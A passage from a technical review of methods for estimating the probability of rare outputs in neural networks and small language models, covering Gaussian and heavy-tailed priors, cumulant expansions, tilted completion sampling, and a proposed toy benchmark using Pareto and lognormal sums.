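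The extra width alone can have a large effect. Suppose a target wins when an equally weighted sum of all 512 coordinates, scaled to unit variance under the Gaussian prior, exceeds 6. The Gaussian prior gives this a probability of 10^-9, and the prior with five degrees of freedom gives about 2 × 10^-6. Almost all of the increase comes from the larger standard deviation, because the sum of so many independent coordinates is still close to Gaussian at this level. A single big jump contributes only about 10^-7.

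In another comparison, Parulekar and Liu replaced the independent coordinates with a multivariate t-distribution, in which one random factor scales all the coordinates together. Severe underestimates on the hexadecimal inputs fell from 8% to 0%, a difference of one target. For the weighted sum above, this prior gives a probability of about 9 × 10^-4, roughly 400 times the probability under the prior with independent coordinates. The count of severe underestimates excludes overestimates, so it cannot be used to tell whether such a prior is far too wide.

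Parulekar and Liu treat five degrees of freedom as a tuned compromise. They think the worst errors are more likely to come from a mismatch in the prior's tail than from a slowly mixing Markov chain. Their diagnostics support this view, since the score loses most of its correlation with earlier values within tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 steps at each level.

The benchmark's reference probabilities are themselves uncertain. A target of probability 10^-9 occurs about 4.3 times in 2^32 inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of about 48%. The error is 15% at 10^-8 and 5% at 10^-7. Selection also biases reference values upward near the lower limit, because a token must occur at least five times to enter the benchmark. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10^-10 does so about 7% of the time, and its reference value is then at least twice the true value. These errors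 are small compared with the methods' own, but they would hide the difference between two good estimators.

### Cumulants in random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) avoid sampling in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study fully connected networks with Gaussian inputs and weights that are random but fixed, as in a network before training. Their algorithm calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer.

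The algorithm describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first two orders are the means and covariances, the third measures skewness, and all orders from the third upwards are zero for a Gaussian. A simple formula gives the cumulants after multiplication by a weight matrix. The algorithm approximates the effect of the activation function with a series of polynomials, keeping only the terms up to a chosen order K.

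At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions reduced the mean squared error by a factor of around 1,000 compared with sampling that used the same compute. With four hidden layers, the factor was 10 to 100, and with eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows no faster than (depth/width)^K. The same ratio appears in Hanin and Nica's theorem, although that theorem averages over the weights.

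The rare-event test replaced the last activation function with an indicator of whether its input exceeds 3. The algorithm used third-order cumulants and took about as much compute as 5,695 samples, with which crude Monte Carlo can reach probabilities of about 2 × 10^-4. The algorithm's relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it beat the alternatives down to about 2 × 10^-8, which is nearly 10,000 times smaller. Below that, no method did much better than an estimate of zero.

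One of the alternatives estimated the mean and variance by sampling and assumed a Gaussian tail. Another also estimated the third cumulant and was more accurate. The inputs to the indicator are therefore close to Gaussian but skewed enough to affect the tail. For a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and skewness κ, the usual third-order correction is

P(X > x) ≈ P(Z > x) + (κ/6)(x² - 1) φ(x),

where Z is standard normal and φ is its density. The table applies it to a lognormal variable with skewness 0.1, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

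| Threshold | Gaussian | With third cumulant | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.26 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-5 |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10^-9 | 4.5 × 10^-9 | 2.0 × 10^-8 |

The correction recovers most of the difference at the first threshold but is too low by a factor of more than four at the second. Cumulants describe a distribution around its centre, so a fixed number of them becomes less useful further into the tail.

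The correction is useless when a single big jump causes the rare event. The sum of two standard lognormals exceeds 133, which is 42 standard deviations above the mean, with probability 1.08 × 10^-6, but the formula gives about 10^-388. A Pareto variable with α of 3 or less has no finite third cumulant. The success of Wu and colleagues is thus evidence that wide random networks with Gaussian inputs have nearly Gaussian tails down to probabilities of about one in a million. This evidence does not extend to trained networks, for which they do not expect the present algorithm to work well.

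### Tilted sampling of completions

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate probabilities for whole completions instead of single tokens. The prompt is fixed, and the randomness comes from the model's choice of each token. They use a model with about 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and generate 100 tokens at a time.

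Dorman and colleagues' sampler tilts the distribution of completions toward higher scores. At each step it cuts the current completion at a random point and uses the model to generate a new ending. If the new completion has a higher score, the sampler accepts it. If the score is lower by d, the sampler accepts it with probability exp(-λd), where λ is the strength of the tilt. Dorman and colleagues increased λ in stages and combined the samples from all the stages to recover the original distribution.

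One score was the completion's log-probability. The other was a readability index,

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) - 21.43,

which is higher for harder text. Both had strongly non-Gaussian distributions. With about the same number of generated tokens as direct sampling, the tilted sampler measured densities several orders of magnitude lower. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some tail estimates changed by nearly their whole value, so the most extreme ones are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

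Some very rare completions had such high values on the readability index that the sampler rejected nearly every later proposal, so Dorman and colleagues capped the index at 15. Even with the cap, strongly tilted chains often stayed in highly repetitive text. In one example, the model invented a rhinoceros with a name like "Trurururu" and repeated "ru" more than 50 times.

Such text resembles a single big jump, since one word can produce the whole excess. Adding a 120-letter word to a text of 30 words that average four letters raises the index by about 18 points. With λ = 1, the sampler would accept a return to the ordinary score with probability of about exp(-18), or 1.5 × 10^-8.

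The word, however, grows in small steps. Suppose each "ru" follows the last with probability 0.95 and adds 0.3 points to the index. The length of the repetition then has an exponential tail, and any λ above about 0.17 makes longer repetitions more likely than shorter ones, up to the 100-token limit. This would explain why strong tilts get stuck at an extreme value, and how the sampler could reach such text, since it can keep a partly repetitive completion and extend it.

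The cap turns the method into the bounded tilt described earlier, with weight exp(θ min(x, u)). It keeps the most extreme completions from dominating the sample, but makes all values above 15 indistinguishable.

### How to test these estimators on heavy-tailed sums

None of these four papers tests an estimator on a Pareto or lognormal sum. Parulekar and Liu run synthetic experiments, but only to check their loss function.

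Such a test needs a toy model that the estimators can treat like a language model. The model reads two independent tokens, each representing a number. The target output's logit is the sum S of the two numbers, and the only other output has a constant logit u, so the target has the higher logit exactly when S > u. A vocabulary of about 3,500 tokens is enough to cover the numbers from 0.01 to 10^13 in steps of 1%. Each token gets the probability of its interval under the Pareto or lognormal distribution. There are about 12 million pairs of tokens, and adding up the probabilities of those with S > u gives a reference value without sampling error. Normal and exponential values provide the light-tailed controls.

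The tester should score the raw estimates. Fitting an adjustment across several thresholds of the same sum could make even GLD look accurate, because the true probability and the estimate are both smooth functions of the threshold u.

QLD normally uses the direction of the shortest winning vector. With a single rival, this vector is perpendicular to the boundary of the winning region, so the component a completely determines S, and QLD needs 1/p samples even for normal variables. To test the effect of the tail, the tester has to use a different direction, setting a to one summand and b to the other.

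The choice between S and ln S as the logit also matters. The event S > u is the same as ln S > ln u, but tilting by ln S multiplies the density by a power of S instead of an exponential. For two Pareto variables with α = 1 and p = 10^-9, independent draws from this tilt with T = 1.05 have a relative variance of about 30. MHIS might therefore fail when the logit is S and succeed when it is ln S. Its gradient-based proposals could still make it fail with ln S, so the test should also run the chain with proposals that don't use gradients. Using ln S would not help ITGIS, because the gradient of ln S is still proportional to each token's own number.

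Splitting has a similar problem with units, even if its prior is the true distribution. Suppose one Pareto variable is near a million and the other is near 1. The Markov chain uses the same step size for both. Steps of about 1 suit the smaller variable but move the larger one by only about 30 over 900 steps, so copies of the same survivor remain almost identical. After eight or nine levels, nearly all the particles descend from a few ancestors, and the estimate falls far below the true value. If the chain instead takes steps in the logarithms of the variables, one step size suits both.

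The completion sampler would have trouble finding the event. When it redraws a Pareto summand from the original distribution, the new value exceeds u with probability about p/2, whatever the tilt. There is no equivalent of the growing word, so the search takes on the order of 1/p steps.

The table collects these predictions for a probability of 10^-9. They are deductions, not measurements.

| Estimator | Two normal summands | Two Pareto summands, α = 1 |
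|---|---|---|
| ITGIS, or MHIS with logit S | accurate at a suitable T | misses the jump or stays at the largest value |
| GLD, unadjusted | accurate | no stable mean or variance to fit |
| QLD, one summand in each component | positive from about 32,000 samples | usually zero below a billion samples |
| Splitting with the true prior | accurate | far too low in original units, accurate in logarithms |
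| Third-cumulant correction | accurate | cumulants do not exist |
| Completion sampler | accurate after a long enough run | about 1/p steps to find the event |

If a method failed on the normal sum, that would point to a programming error or too small a budget, since every method in the table should handle that case. If it succeeded on the normal sum but failed on the Pareto sum, that would confirm that the method depends on how the event comes about. Its estimates for a language model would need separate evidence that the event builds up from several contributions. If it succeeded on both, its errors on real models would have to come from something else, such as dependence between activations or a failed search for inputs.

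The toy model could also separate the effects of tail shape and width in Parulekar and Liu's experiment. A tester could generate artificial activations with a known number of degrees of freedom, give all the priors the same variance, and count overestimates as well as underestimates. If the Gaussian prior still failed only on the heavy-tailed activations, tail shape would be the cause. If matching the variance removed most of the failures, width would be the main explanation for the original result.

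Given how QLD behaves on sums, its results on transformers are evidence about the transformers' tails. If a or b alone had to make a rare jump, QLD would nearly always return zero for targets with probabilities near 10^-9. Parulekar and Liu found that it avoids zero estimates and usually overestimates. Ordinary values of a and b can therefore combine to produce even very rare targets, as expected if the events build up from moderate contributions. But the overestimates also mean that many of these combinations seldom or never occur in real activations, so the real events could still arise in another way.
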